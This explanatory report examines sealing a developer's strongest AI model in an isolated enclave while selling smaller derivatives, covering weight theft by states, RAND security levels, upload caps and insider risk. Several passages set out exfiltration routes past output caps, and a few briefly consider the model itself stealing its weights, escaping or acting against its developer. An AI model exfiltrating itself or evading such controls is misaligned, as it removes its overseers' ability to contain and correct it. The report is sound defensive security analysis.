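# Keeping the most capable AI model in a sealed enclave while selling smaller derivatives

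## What are model weights, copies and a sealed enclave?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general-purpose AI models at great expense and sell the use of them over the internet. For most of the industry's history the model on sale has been the best one the company had, or close to it, running in many data centres at once to keep up with demand. Some people now propose separating the two. The developer would keep its strongest model in very few copies at an isolated, heavily guarded computing site, a sealed enclave, and would serve customers with a derivative: a smaller model trained from the strong one, an older model, or a restricted version. The main aim is to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the strongest model. (The "secure enclave" in a phone is something else, a small protected area on a chip.)

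### The file

A large AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a comparatively short program that combines them. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months on thousands of chips, and afterwards they stay fixed. Inference is running the finished model. The model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word.

The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. For a model with 2.8 trillion weights at one byte each, that is

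2,800,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 2.8 terabytes,

which fits on a portable drive and takes about 37 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit line. A real model of this size exists. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) at four bits, or half a byte, each. That makes 1.4 terabytes. The released file is a little bigger, about 1.5 terabytes according to Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, probably in part because Moonshot left some components uncompressed. The leading American developers do not publish the sizes of their models, so K3 is the best available stand-in.

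A thief who copies a model's weights has nearly everything needed to run it. RAND (2024), the American research organisation whose report on securing model weights supplies much of the vocabulary here, names only two other things the thief needs. One is chips to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens generated. The other is the architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thinks a thief might work it out from the structure of the file. The developer has already paid for the training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old.

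Kimi K3 illustrates what holding the weights allows, because Moonshot gave them away. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* explains that companies can retrain the model on their own data and run it on their own machines without going through Moonshot. Raymond reported compressed versions by outsiders the day after the release. Someone with a stolen closed model would have a harder start, with no instructions and perhaps no compatible software, but competent engineers could solve those problems without the developer's help.

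Once others have the weights, the developer loses control over how the model is used. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observes that developers of models with openly released weights have much less ability to monitor misuse when people run the models on their own hardware. The developer also cannot cut off an account or withdraw the model. In *Security*, a 2025 talk, Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on protecting AI data centres, warned that whoever steals the weights can strip out the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

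Besides weights, developers hold algorithmic insights worth stealing, the methods and know-how for training a model, and these are much harder to lock up. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, finds them spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, where a short conversation can be enough to give one away. An enclave can contain a weights file, but engineers still carry what they know when they leave.

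### Why there are so many copies

To run a model, the operator loads its weights into the fast memory of a group of chips. One full set of loaded weights is a serving copy. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights sit in 896 blocks ("experts"), and it uses 16 of them for each token. Producing a token therefore uses only 104 billion weights, under 4 per cent of the total. But the selection changes from token to token, so the operator still has to load the whole set.

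Raymond estimates that one copy needs 12 to 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips to run at a practical speed, in a system costing 100 to 200 million yen. For serious deployment, Moonshot recommends linked groups of 64 or more chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. The chips in a group have to exchange data constantly. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 on 192 hardware and network configurations and found that communication took 89 per cent of the running time on average. The exact share matters little, because this is a simulation and the average includes some poor configurations (the slowest took about fifteen times as long as the fastest). The heavy communication explains why operators keep a serving copy within one tightly wired cluster, and why every site that serves the model holds the full set of weights.

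A popular service needs far more tokens per second than one copy of a model can write. Suppose, as a made-up example, that customers want a million tokens a second and each copy can write 10,000. The developer then needs 100 copies, which take 6,400 chips at 64 chips each. It will usually spread them over several sites to be near customers and to keep the service running if one building fails. There are also backups and copies for research, and Thiergart said in May 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A thief needs only one of these copies, however well the others are guarded.

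Here is what happens when a customer sends a question.

1. The text travels encrypted over the internet to a gateway at the data centre's edge, which checks the customer's account and usage limits.
2. Software there converts the text into tokens. It may also screen the request for forbidden uses.
3. A scheduler passes the tokens to a serving copy with spare capacity.
4. The chips process the whole question, then produce the answer one token at a time. In K3 every token passes through 93 layers of calculation, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next.
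5. Software turns the tokens back into text, perhaps screens it again, and sends it out through the gateway.

The weights stay in the chips' memory, and the customer receives only text. But the machines holding the weights are now connected, through several layers of software, to a gateway that anyone with an account can reach. An attacker who finds a flaw in each layer could get to the weights.

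### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The protection needed depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them, and defines a matching security level for each. A system needs SL3, for example, to withstand OC3 attacks.

| Security level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough scale of the attack | Example |
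|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| SL2 | OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| SL3 | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | A disgruntled member of the research team |
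| SL4 | OC4, standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | A routine operation by a national intelligence agency |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | One of the few operations that a leading power ranks highest |

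Unlike the other attackers in the table, the insider in the SL3 row may have almost no budget and still cause as much trouble as a criminal gang. RAND groups the two because defending against either takes a similar level of investment.

"State-grade" protection could mean SL4 or SL5, because states carry out both OC4 and OC5 operations. The leading cyber powers can each mount OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, and SL4 is meant to stop most of those. An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation, and its people may be years ahead of publicly known techniques. Advocates of the enclave mean SL5, because they worry about a top intelligence service that has made one particular model a priority.

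RAND defines SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. The measures listed for each level are expert estimates of the minimum needed, made in consultation with specialists, who disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

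### Strongest model inside, derivative outside

The proposal depends on having something else to sell, and the usual candidate is a smaller model made by distillation. In distillation, a developer trains the smaller model, called the student, on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. The student gains part of the teacher's ability and needs fewer chips to run. Outsiders can also distill a model by collecting answers from the developer's public service, which is called adversarial distillation. White House officials have accused Moonshot of using it on Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Digital Trends reported that Moonshot had not publicly responded.

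Under the proposal, a developer finishes training its strongest model inside the enclave, and the weights stay there. A few serving copies run on chips at the same site. Staff send them questions and research tasks, including writing training material for the student, through a narrow interface that returns text and has no command for copying the weights. Once the developer has trained and tested the student, it copies the student's weights to ordinary data centres around the world, where customers use it. If someone steals the student, the developer loses a weaker model that it had already accepted some risk of losing.

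RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research on the trained model, internal deployment (the developer's use of the model for its own work), public service over the internet, and installation on a customer's premises. The proposal removes the last two for the strongest model. The enclave still has to accommodate the other three, which involve many people and a lot of computing.

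The security problems depend on the kind of derivative. An older model raises no new problem, as its weights are already outside. A restricted version raises a serious one if it is the strongest model's weights with filters in front, because serving it to the public would put those weights back in data centres everywhere, and a thief could take them without the filters. The difficulty with a distilled student is where to train it. If it is trained outside, only the teacher's text has to leave the enclave, and ten billion tokens of text come to roughly 45 gigabytes, against 2,800 for the teacher's weights in the example above. If it is trained inside, a large file of weights has to leave, and someone must check that the file really is the student.

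The traffic across the boundary should therefore be small and of a few known kinds. Questions, data and software updates go in, and a limited volume of text comes out. Updates need particular care because an attacker may hide something in them. If the developer caps the outgoing line at one megabit per second, it can carry about 28,000 tokens of text a second, which is enough for many researchers. A thief who took over the entire line would need about 260 days to send out the 2.8 terabytes of weights. If the same site served the public at the million tokens a second assumed earlier, the permitted text alone would amount to 2.8 terabytes in about a week, and a thief disguising weights as answers would have far more traffic to hide in. Storing the weights at half a byte each would halve both times. The risk from this extra traffic is a large part of the case for keeping customers away from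 the strongest model.

An enclave can be more or less sealed. RAND's SL5 description calls for keeping weights on a completely isolated network "except for production use", which accounts for most use of a commercial model. Thiergart listed it as an open question whether inference could continue at all at SL5. A copy on a disconnected disk in a vault is about as sealed as possible, but nobody can use it there. Security falls a little when twenty researchers can query the model, more when the whole company can, and still more when the developer gives vetted outsiders access. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Two developers could both truthfully say that they keep their strongest model in a sealed enclave, yet differ greatly in how many people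 have access, how many copies exist and how many connections the enclave has.

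## Who has proposed sealing the strongest model, and in what form?

Few writers have argued for both sealing the strongest model and selling a weaker one. People worried about spies have called for locking up model weights, but most have not discussed what customers would buy instead. Commentators on the AI business have written about withheld models, but usually with hackers or rival companies in mind. The one detailed account that combines sealing and selling is a forecast rather than a recommendation.

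### Calls for state-proof weights

The best-known demand for sealing the strongest model came in 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his online essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought China would gain little from stealing GPT-4, but he feared the theft of a model able to do AI research itself, because China could immediately use it to build better models and wipe out any American lead. He valued that lead mainly because a country a year or two ahead, unlike one only a month ahead, could stop for six months to make its systems safe. He also wanted to keep weights from terrorists and to test possibly uncontrollable models where they could not get out.

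His list of measures includes data centres with no outside connections ("air-gapped"), guards on the scale of a military base, rooms built for classified material for staff to work in, approval from more than one person to run any code, and constant test attacks by the National Security Agency or a similar body. He wanted the clusters that run models to have the same protection as those that train them, because he argued that the clusters running models will probably be larger and that developers will be tempted to put automated researchers on them.

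Applied literally, this would end public sale of the strongest model, since a data centre with no outside connection cannot answer customers. Aschenbrenner did not draw that conclusion, and the chapter does not propose selling a smaller model. He conceded that a 10 per cent slowdown could hurt one company against its competitors, but thought the country would be better off with 90 per cent of the speed than with its secrets stolen. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a later forum post, predicts that security strong enough to keep out states would slow safety research a lot, along with everything else.

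Aschenbrenner doubted that companies could secure the weights alone. A security expert had told him that if China made getting them its first priority, it would probably succeed even against an all-out private effort, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) called the necessary security unprecedented and compared it with Los Alamos, the closed town where the United States designed the atomic bomb.

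Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that a developer needs SL5 protection for its weights once AI makes research ten times faster. He made the argument in the comments on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*, a forum post from the days after OpenAI announced its o3 model. He thought the developer would soon also need SL5 protection for its algorithmic secrets and against unauthorised internal use, such as a foreign power running its weapons research on the developer's own machines. He said the requirement is weaker if "ten times" refers only to the labour going into research, because other bottlenecks could still hold progress back.

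Greenblatt also said what he meant by state-proof. An attack among China's three highest-priority cyber operations of the year should fail, with a probability of 80 to 90 per cent, to get the weights within two years. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, set a different test for the top level, a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. That sounds stricter and is probably looser. If an attacker made twelve such attempts in a row over two years, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the weights would survive with a probability of

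0.95¹² ≈ 0.54.

To meet Greenblatt's standard, the defence would need a 98 or 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt. The comparison is rough because real attempts are not independent. A failed attack alerts the defender and teaches the attacker something.

Dean used a separate scale for algorithmic secrets, in which the defender fails if more than one of the ten most important kilobytes from the past month leaks. He estimated that around a thousand employees at a leading American company had broad access to these secrets and could probably reproduce some of them from memory.

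A commenter, jbash, who had worked in formal security, rejected Greenblatt's standard. jbash wrote that no one should expect to protect a file from such an attacker for two years while the file is in use, and that no company would adopt the necessary isolation and control of suppliers. Security that strict would practically shut a developer down and let a less careful one take its place. Selling a derivative partly answers the commercial objection, because the company would still have a product. The technical objection remains, because staff would use the sealed file every day.

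*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds the AI system itself as a possible thief. It recommends that, once rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities has become possible, security should stop both people and AI systems, inside or outside the company, from stealing critical AI software. An enclave designed only against human spies might let the model's own work pass through with little inspection.

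### A forecast with the strongest model inside and a small one on sale

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) described month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might reach superhuman AI. Dean's forecast is a supplement to it. OpenBrain at first sells its strong models, releasing Agent-1 when competitors catch up with its previous product and later a version called Agent-1-mini at a tenth of the price. In January 2027 it decides not to release the next model, Agent-2. The company cites the model's dangers, but according to the narrators it really wants to concentrate on its own AI research.

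China steals Agent-2 a month later. Using an insider's administrator credentials, the attackers copy about 4 per cent of the weights from each of some 25 servers, in pieces of roughly 100 gigabytes. At just under a gigabyte per second from each server, each piece takes a couple of minutes to transfer, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. OpenBrain had withheld the model from customers but had not sealed it. Copies were running on many servers, employees could reach them, and the building's outgoing connections were fast. Sending the same three terabytes over the one-megabit line imagined in the previous section would take about nine months.

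The successor, Agent-3, also stays in-house. In July 2027, after rivals release models nearly as good as OpenBrain's from January, the company starts selling Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper. This is almost exactly the enclave scheme's commercial arrangement, but the scheme assumes that the developer could tolerate losing the derivative, and by this stage of the scenario it couldn't. Outside testers retrain Agent-3-mini on public data about biological weapons and find that it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions. The government concludes that terrorists who got hold of its weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation.

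*AI 2027* is a scenario that its writers call "not a recommendation". They say their uncertainty grows sharply after 2026, and they have since moved their forecasts later. The scenario illustrates how a company could drift into this arrangement for competitive reasons and add theft protection too late.

### No outside use, vetted use and delayed release

By spring 2026, companies were withholding some models from general release. On 7 April Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and offered it only to selected companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. A week later OpenAI said it would give vetted users a version of GPT-5.4 with stronger hacking abilities. The Economist discussed both in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) and expected staggered release to become normal for the strongest systems.

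In the strictest arrangement, nobody outside the company uses the model, as with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, so the weights need to be only where the company's own staff and machines use them. A looser arrangement is vetted access, as in Project Glasswing, which limits who may send the model questions but leaves the developer to decide where to keep the weights. The developer could answer a few dozen partners from a single enclave over a low-bandwidth connection, or put copies in ordinary data centres and check passwords. Only the single enclave does much to protect the weights from a spy.

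The third arrangement is to delay the model's full release. In late June 2026, TechCentral carried a Reuters report that OpenAI was postponing the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. A small group of vetted partners got access first, and OpenAI expected a broader release within weeks. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary process in which developers offer certain models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. OpenAI warned against making this level of government access permanent.

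A delay protects a model's weights only until release day, when the developer copies them to the public service. But if a developer trains a new strongest model every six months and waits six months before selling each one, its customers always use the previous model, and the current strongest model's weights are never in the public data centres. A 30-day delay is too short for this, because the developer is unlikely to have a successor ready by then.

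Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests capping outgoing data, as an enclave would, at a data centre that serves the public, so that the model need not be withheld. Only the model's answers count against the cap, since customers' questions travel the other way. The answers can be compressed by having a weaker model at each end predict the text and sending only the corrections. The company's own heavy use can stay in a neighbouring building. Whether this works depends on how many tokens the model writes compared with its number of weights, which Redwood calls the main uncertainty. At the million tokens a second assumed in the previous section, a model the size of Kimi K3 would write as many tokens as it has weights in about 32 days, so the compression would have to work very well.

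### Distilled, older and restricted derivatives

AI companies commonly sell distilled models. In written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) explained that the big AI companies routinely distil their own most advanced models into lighter ones, and gave Google's Gemini Flash series as an example. Google makes Flash because customers want something fast and cheap. This does nothing for security, because Google also sells the larger Gemini models. Under the enclave proposal, a company would still sell distilled models but would stop selling the larger model they came from.

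Anthropic's lineup in April 2026 is a real case of an older model standing in for a stronger one. The public could use Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview went to Glasswing members at five times the price. However Mythos was protected, its weights were not on the machines that served the general public.

By June that had changed, and Anthropic was offering Fable 5 for wide public use and Mythos 5 to selected organisations. According to the Reuters report, the two use the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for Mythos. A spy could therefore target the data centres that serve Fable 5 to the public to steal the model that also powers Mythos 5. Fable's safeguards may hinder a customer who wants help with hacking, but a thief could remove them.

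The US government's decisions about Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were about who could use them, and it could have made the same decisions wherever the weights were stored. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone after an export-control order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 was still waiting for approval.

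### Reasons for withholding, and which arrangement serves them

The Economist's April article gives three commercial advantages of restricting access to a model, none of which requires an enclave. First, "that which is locked up is harder to steal", though the theft the article describes is adversarial distillation by Chinese companies, which collect a model's answers without obtaining its weights. Second, a company short of chips can take on customers when it has room. Third, makers of independent tools such as the coding program Cursor cannot build on a model they cannot access, which pushes customers towards the developer's own tools.

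Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* makes the commercial point that open models, mainly Chinese, distil and commoditise the leading models once they are released. eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained* raises the possibility of keeping the most sensitive models off public services altogether. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice about a TIME article, covers restrictions on Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind prompted by worries about misuse for cyberattacks and in biological research.

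Sorting the derivatives against these reasons gives the following.

| Reason for withholding | A distilled or older model on sale | The same weights on sale with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A state stealing the weights | Helps, if the strongest weights also sit in few, well-guarded places | Does not help |
| Customers misusing the model | Helps as far as the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability | Helps while the safeguards hold |
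| Rivals distilling the model | Limits them to the weaker model's answers | Denies them only the answers that the safeguards block |
| The model escaping or acting against its developer | Helps only if the enclave also confines the model during internal use | Does not help |
| Too few chips | Helps if the model on sale is cheaper to run | Does not help |

The reasons also last for different lengths of time. Anthropic staged the release of Mythos so that companies could patch their defences before hackers got the model, and that reason weakens as they do so. Protection against a state has to last until the state gets a comparable model elsewhere. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, expected economic and security constraints to keep limiting access to the strongest AI, and noted that Glasswing's named partners were all American corporations, which disappointed allied governments. By July 2026 The Economist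 was arguing against such limits. Its leader *America should not imprison frontier AI* called for better regulation instead, with China's free models catching up. The faster they do, the sooner a sealed model stops being worth stealing, and the less a developer gains by having sealed it.

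## How much harder does sealing make theft by a state?

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine groups that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. Attackers had already used the great majority of them against real targets. Strong defenses against one group do not make up for weak defenses against another, because any one group can be enough to steal the weights. Sealing the model limits how a state can attack from a distance, but does much less against attacks that need a person or a piece of hardware inside the building.

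### What the attacker loses

The developer in the earlier example serves the public with 100 copies of its strongest model on 6,400 chips at several sites. Suppose it moves to five copies on 320 chips in one building.

Sealing first reduces the number of places to attack. Every site that serves the model has its own guards, contractors and network equipment, and somebody has to deliver the file there. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public design for a sealed site. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that Thiergart co-leads. It confines each "Weight Enclave" to a single building and forbids direct network links between enclaves. A file too large for the enclave's outgoing line has to travel on an encrypted disk. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions may make it impossible to train one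 model across several distant sites.

A public service needs engineers on call around the clock, for every site, who can log in to the machines. An enclave can let many employees query the model while allowing only a few to handle the file that holds its weights. If a thousand employees can query the model and only twenty of them can handle the file, a password stolen from one of the other 980 would let a spy query the model but not copy the weights, unless the interface itself has a flaw. Thiergart and colleagues propose grading staff in five levels and requiring two people for any operation on the weights, at least one of them from the top level. Everyone else who enters the protected area, including vendors, would have an escort.

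Sealing also removes the gateway that strangers can reach. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and that finding a particular bug is a detail. Researchers reported 21 high-severity flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, leading software for encrypting web traffic, and RAND expects capable states to hold several unreported flaws in common software at any time. The SL5 draft bans every outside connection to the network around the enclave, so an attacker must compromise something that staff carry in or equipment installed before the site was sealed. States have done this before. The Stuxnet malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges is generally thought to have crossed onto an isolated network on USB drives.

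The last thing to shrink is the outgoing line, and here the gain can be calculated.

### Upload limits

A hardware cap on outgoing data limits theft even when nobody notices it. RAND includes one among its SL4 measures, and the SL5 draft treats it as the last defense if everything else fails. The cap must allow legitimate traffic, so it can be much tighter at a site that serves no customers.

Assume a model of 5 terabytes. Assume also that each token takes two bytes to send, which is roughly what ordinary compression achieves on text that would otherwise take 4.5. If the developer serves the public at a trillion output tokens a day, the traffic is

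1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes a day,

and a thief who controlled all of it could send out the model in two and a half days. If a thousand employees are the only users, and each of them draws 10 million tokens a day, the traffic is

1,000 × 10,000,000 × 2 bytes = 20 gigabytes a day,

and the same theft takes 250 days.

More generally,

days needed = size of file ÷ (tokens per day × bytes per token × share of traffic the thief can use).

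The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Public service | Thousand internal users |
|---|---|---|
| Thief uses all the permitted traffic | 2.5 days | 250 days |
| Thief can use only 1 per cent of it | 250 days | 68 years |
| Developer compresses answers to 1 bit per token and lowers the cap to match | 40 days | 11 years |
| Developer compresses answers to 0.1 bit per token and lowers the cap to match | 400 days | 110 years |
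| Thief first halves the size of the weights | 1.25 days | 125 days |

The second row covers monitoring. Redwood Research, which wanted to make upload limits work for a public service, thought a thief would struggle to use much of the outgoing traffic to carry stolen data. Inventing customers on that scale for weeks would be conspicuous, and users would notice if hiding data in real answers made the wording odd. Redwood suggested putting several independent counters on the outgoing cable, preferably built from different hardware, and regularly shuffling the order of the model's internal units. Shuffling leaves the model's answers unchanged but stops pieces copied on different days from fitting together. It would help more at an enclave, where the thief has to collect pieces for months.

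The compression figures refer to Redwood's scheme of sending only corrections to a weaker model's predictions. In Redwood's experiment with small open models, a smaller model learned to imitate a larger one, and the team measured how much data it would take to correct the smaller model's guesses. It came to less than one bit per token, but Redwood thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures, such as training the large model to be easier to predict. For a public service handling a trillion tokens a day, six months of corrections would come to more than 22 terabytes at one bit per token, over four times the size of the model. At 0.1 bit they would come to a little over 2 terabytes, less than half the model's size, so a thief could not get the whole model out in that time even by using the entire line.

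Redwood's post estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that output limits could cheaply force attackers to get past the building's physical security, and about 60 per cent that they would be a useful line of defence, though its author said he was not a security expert. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and crippling for legitimate use. Sealing removes most of the objection about legitimate use, since there are no customers to slow down, but it doesn't answer the objection that the limits are ineffective.

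Of the ways round a cap, growth in the developer's own use is the worst for this proposal. If the developer runs 100,000 AI agents, each writing as much as one of the thousand employees, internal traffic reaches a trillion tokens a day and the theft again takes two and a half days. Thiergart and colleagues name a developer approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for their standard, and acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send. They suggest putting data-hungry systems inside the enclave, removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave, or sending out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. Their design also sends the traffic to a larger isolated network, so the thief must still get the data out of that network.

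A thief could also use the enclave's own chips to distil the model into a smaller one. Under the 20-gigabyte daily allowance, a 100-gigabyte distilled model could be sent out in five days. Redwood thought the distillation would be hard to do unnoticed, because it would occupy many chips for a long time. An intruder might instead run the model inside the enclave for its own purposes, which Redwood judged considerably less bad than losing the weights but still a serious problem.

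A cap on output does not protect small secrets. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes long. A spy who has already copied an encrypted backup, or intercepted a disk between two enclaves, needs only those 32 bytes, which would fit in a single answer. The keys therefore need at least as much protection as the weights, in hardware that never releases them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that training methods are also small enough to leak.

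### Ways in that stay open

RAND's experts broadly agreed that employees are a significant source of risk. Somebody has to replace failed chips, approve software and hold the keys, and a state can bribe or threaten those people or get its own agent hired. If each operation requires two people, a spy service must recruit both, which is harder but feasible for a service with years to spend. Thiergart gave the example of an engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design from Google, a company that others look to for good security. She thought government clearances were too slow for AI companies and noted that many of their technical staff are not US citizens. Her task force's draft describes its own vetting as the strongest feasible private imitation of a clearance programme, and leaves open whether it is good enough.

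**Supply chain.** An enclave needs the same chips, network switches and cooling equipment as any other data centre, from the same few suppliers. RAND extends hardware inspection to the air conditioners. The SL5 draft would have developers test a sample of their AI chips before using them, and warns that a backdoor installed during manufacture could get round every other protection. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to move production to the United States. The cap limits the damage from this route too, because a doctored chip would still have to get terabytes past it. Software and data are harder to deal with, because an enclave in use needs a steady supply of both. Thiergart and colleagues want incoming data held in a separate area and screened for material designed to corrupt or manipulate the model, but they say the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated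 attackers.

Network limits don't stop someone inside the building from carrying the weights out on a drive. Under the SL5 draft, the protected rooms have no windows or wireless devices, people enter through interlocking double doors, and at least two authorised people are present at all times. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Keeping the model in a single building helps a thief slightly, since a state that knows this also knows where to send its people. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief working in secret. A developer would find it much harder to keep weights from its own government, which can use police and courts as well as hackers.

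An attacker can sometimes reconstruct secrets from side channels, such as a computer's radio emissions, changes in its power draw and the time its computations take. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how feasible this is. RAND's SL5 measures include adding noise and making every computation take the same time, and the SL5 draft adds radio shielding and filtered power. An attacker would probably be after a key, since reading out terabytes of model weights this way would take too long.

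The strong model may also be an attacker, if it has been compromised or has goals its developer did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a form of insider threat, and say that many of the defences against states would also help here. They leave measures specific to this threat for a later version, so their enclave is not yet designed to hold a model that writes much of the enclave's security software.

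### What RAND thought possible in 2024, and what has changed

RAND's recommendations become much more demanding at the higher security levels. Even at SL2, it recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. SL4 adds four independent layers of security, with the critical ones in hardware because RAND does not trust software alone against a state at that level. SL5 requires eight layers, a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, and software and hardware from extremely reliable suppliers or the developer itself.

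RAND also recommended confidential computing, with overwhelming agreement among its experts. The weights stay encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip, which decrypts them there to do the calculation. The developer's key system releases the decryption key only after the chip proves cryptographically that it is genuine and running approved software. An intruder who controls the rest of the server would see only encrypted data. This could protect a model in many data centres at once, so a developer that had it working might not need to seal the model.

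It was not ready in 2024, and by March 2026 it still fell short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Thiergart and colleagues, the protection of memory depends on the server's main processor, which an attacker may control. The makers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks. Nor do current chips stop an attacker from combining permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. Chip design takes years, so developers that want these features by 2029 have to press manufacturers for them now. Irregular, a security company, and Anthropic have published a white paper on the design of such systems. In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 experts and officials ranked the work of implementing confidential computing fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. A national strategy to deter states from stealing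 or sabotaging AI came first, which suggests that few of them expect engineering alone to be enough. (Irregular employs several of the paper's writers and sells security testing.)

RAND judged in 2024 that protecting models that interact with the internet from the most capable attackers "is currently not feasible". SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, based on an interview with two of the report's authors, gives an estimate of up to five years to put the necessary measures in place, which would mean 2029. Its examples of measures that would take a long time are hardware that keeps weights encrypted even while using them, and separate isolated networks for training and research.

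The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, has a similar target date: it wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on SL4, and said the industry was not on track. Her co-authored draft of March 2026 covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting. She had left open a question about running models at SL5, which the draft resolves for public use. The protected network handles training and internal use and contains no "publicly accessible system components", while lower-risk models run outside the enclaves. This is the technical half of the arrangement this report examines, but the draft does not discuss what a company would sell.

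In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the 2024 study, proposed a national programme to reach that level. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published by the same organisation, RAND, in August 2026, is more optimistic. It finds that developers could already build SL5 sites for running trained models with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts joined by data diodes, which let data flow only one way, and uses mathematical proof to check the most important components.

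The two judgements are compatible. RAND's pessimism in 2024 concerned a model connected to the internet and protected with off-the-shelf products. The 2026 design is a purpose-built site with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. An enclave for the strongest model could accept more of these limits than a public service could. However, RAND is still urging interested parties to begin detailed design and prototyping, so nobody has yet shown that such a site can withstand a top intelligence service. The site would also protect a model only after training. The weights will have spent months on a training cluster, which needs to be just as secure, and fixed software will hinder researchers who want to modify the model.

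### Is one copy a thousand times safer than a thousand?

It would be if each copy were a separate target. Suppose every copy has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year. With *N* copies, the chance of losing at least one is

1 − 0.999^*N*,

which is 63 per cent for a thousand copies and 1 per cent for ten. But copies are rarely independent. They run the same software on the same chips, and the same administrators often look after them all. Suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that the attacker finds a weakness common to every copy. Both percentages are invented for illustration.

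| Copies | Risk if every copy is independent | Risk with a shared weakness added |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 71% |
| 10 | 1% | 21% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 20% |

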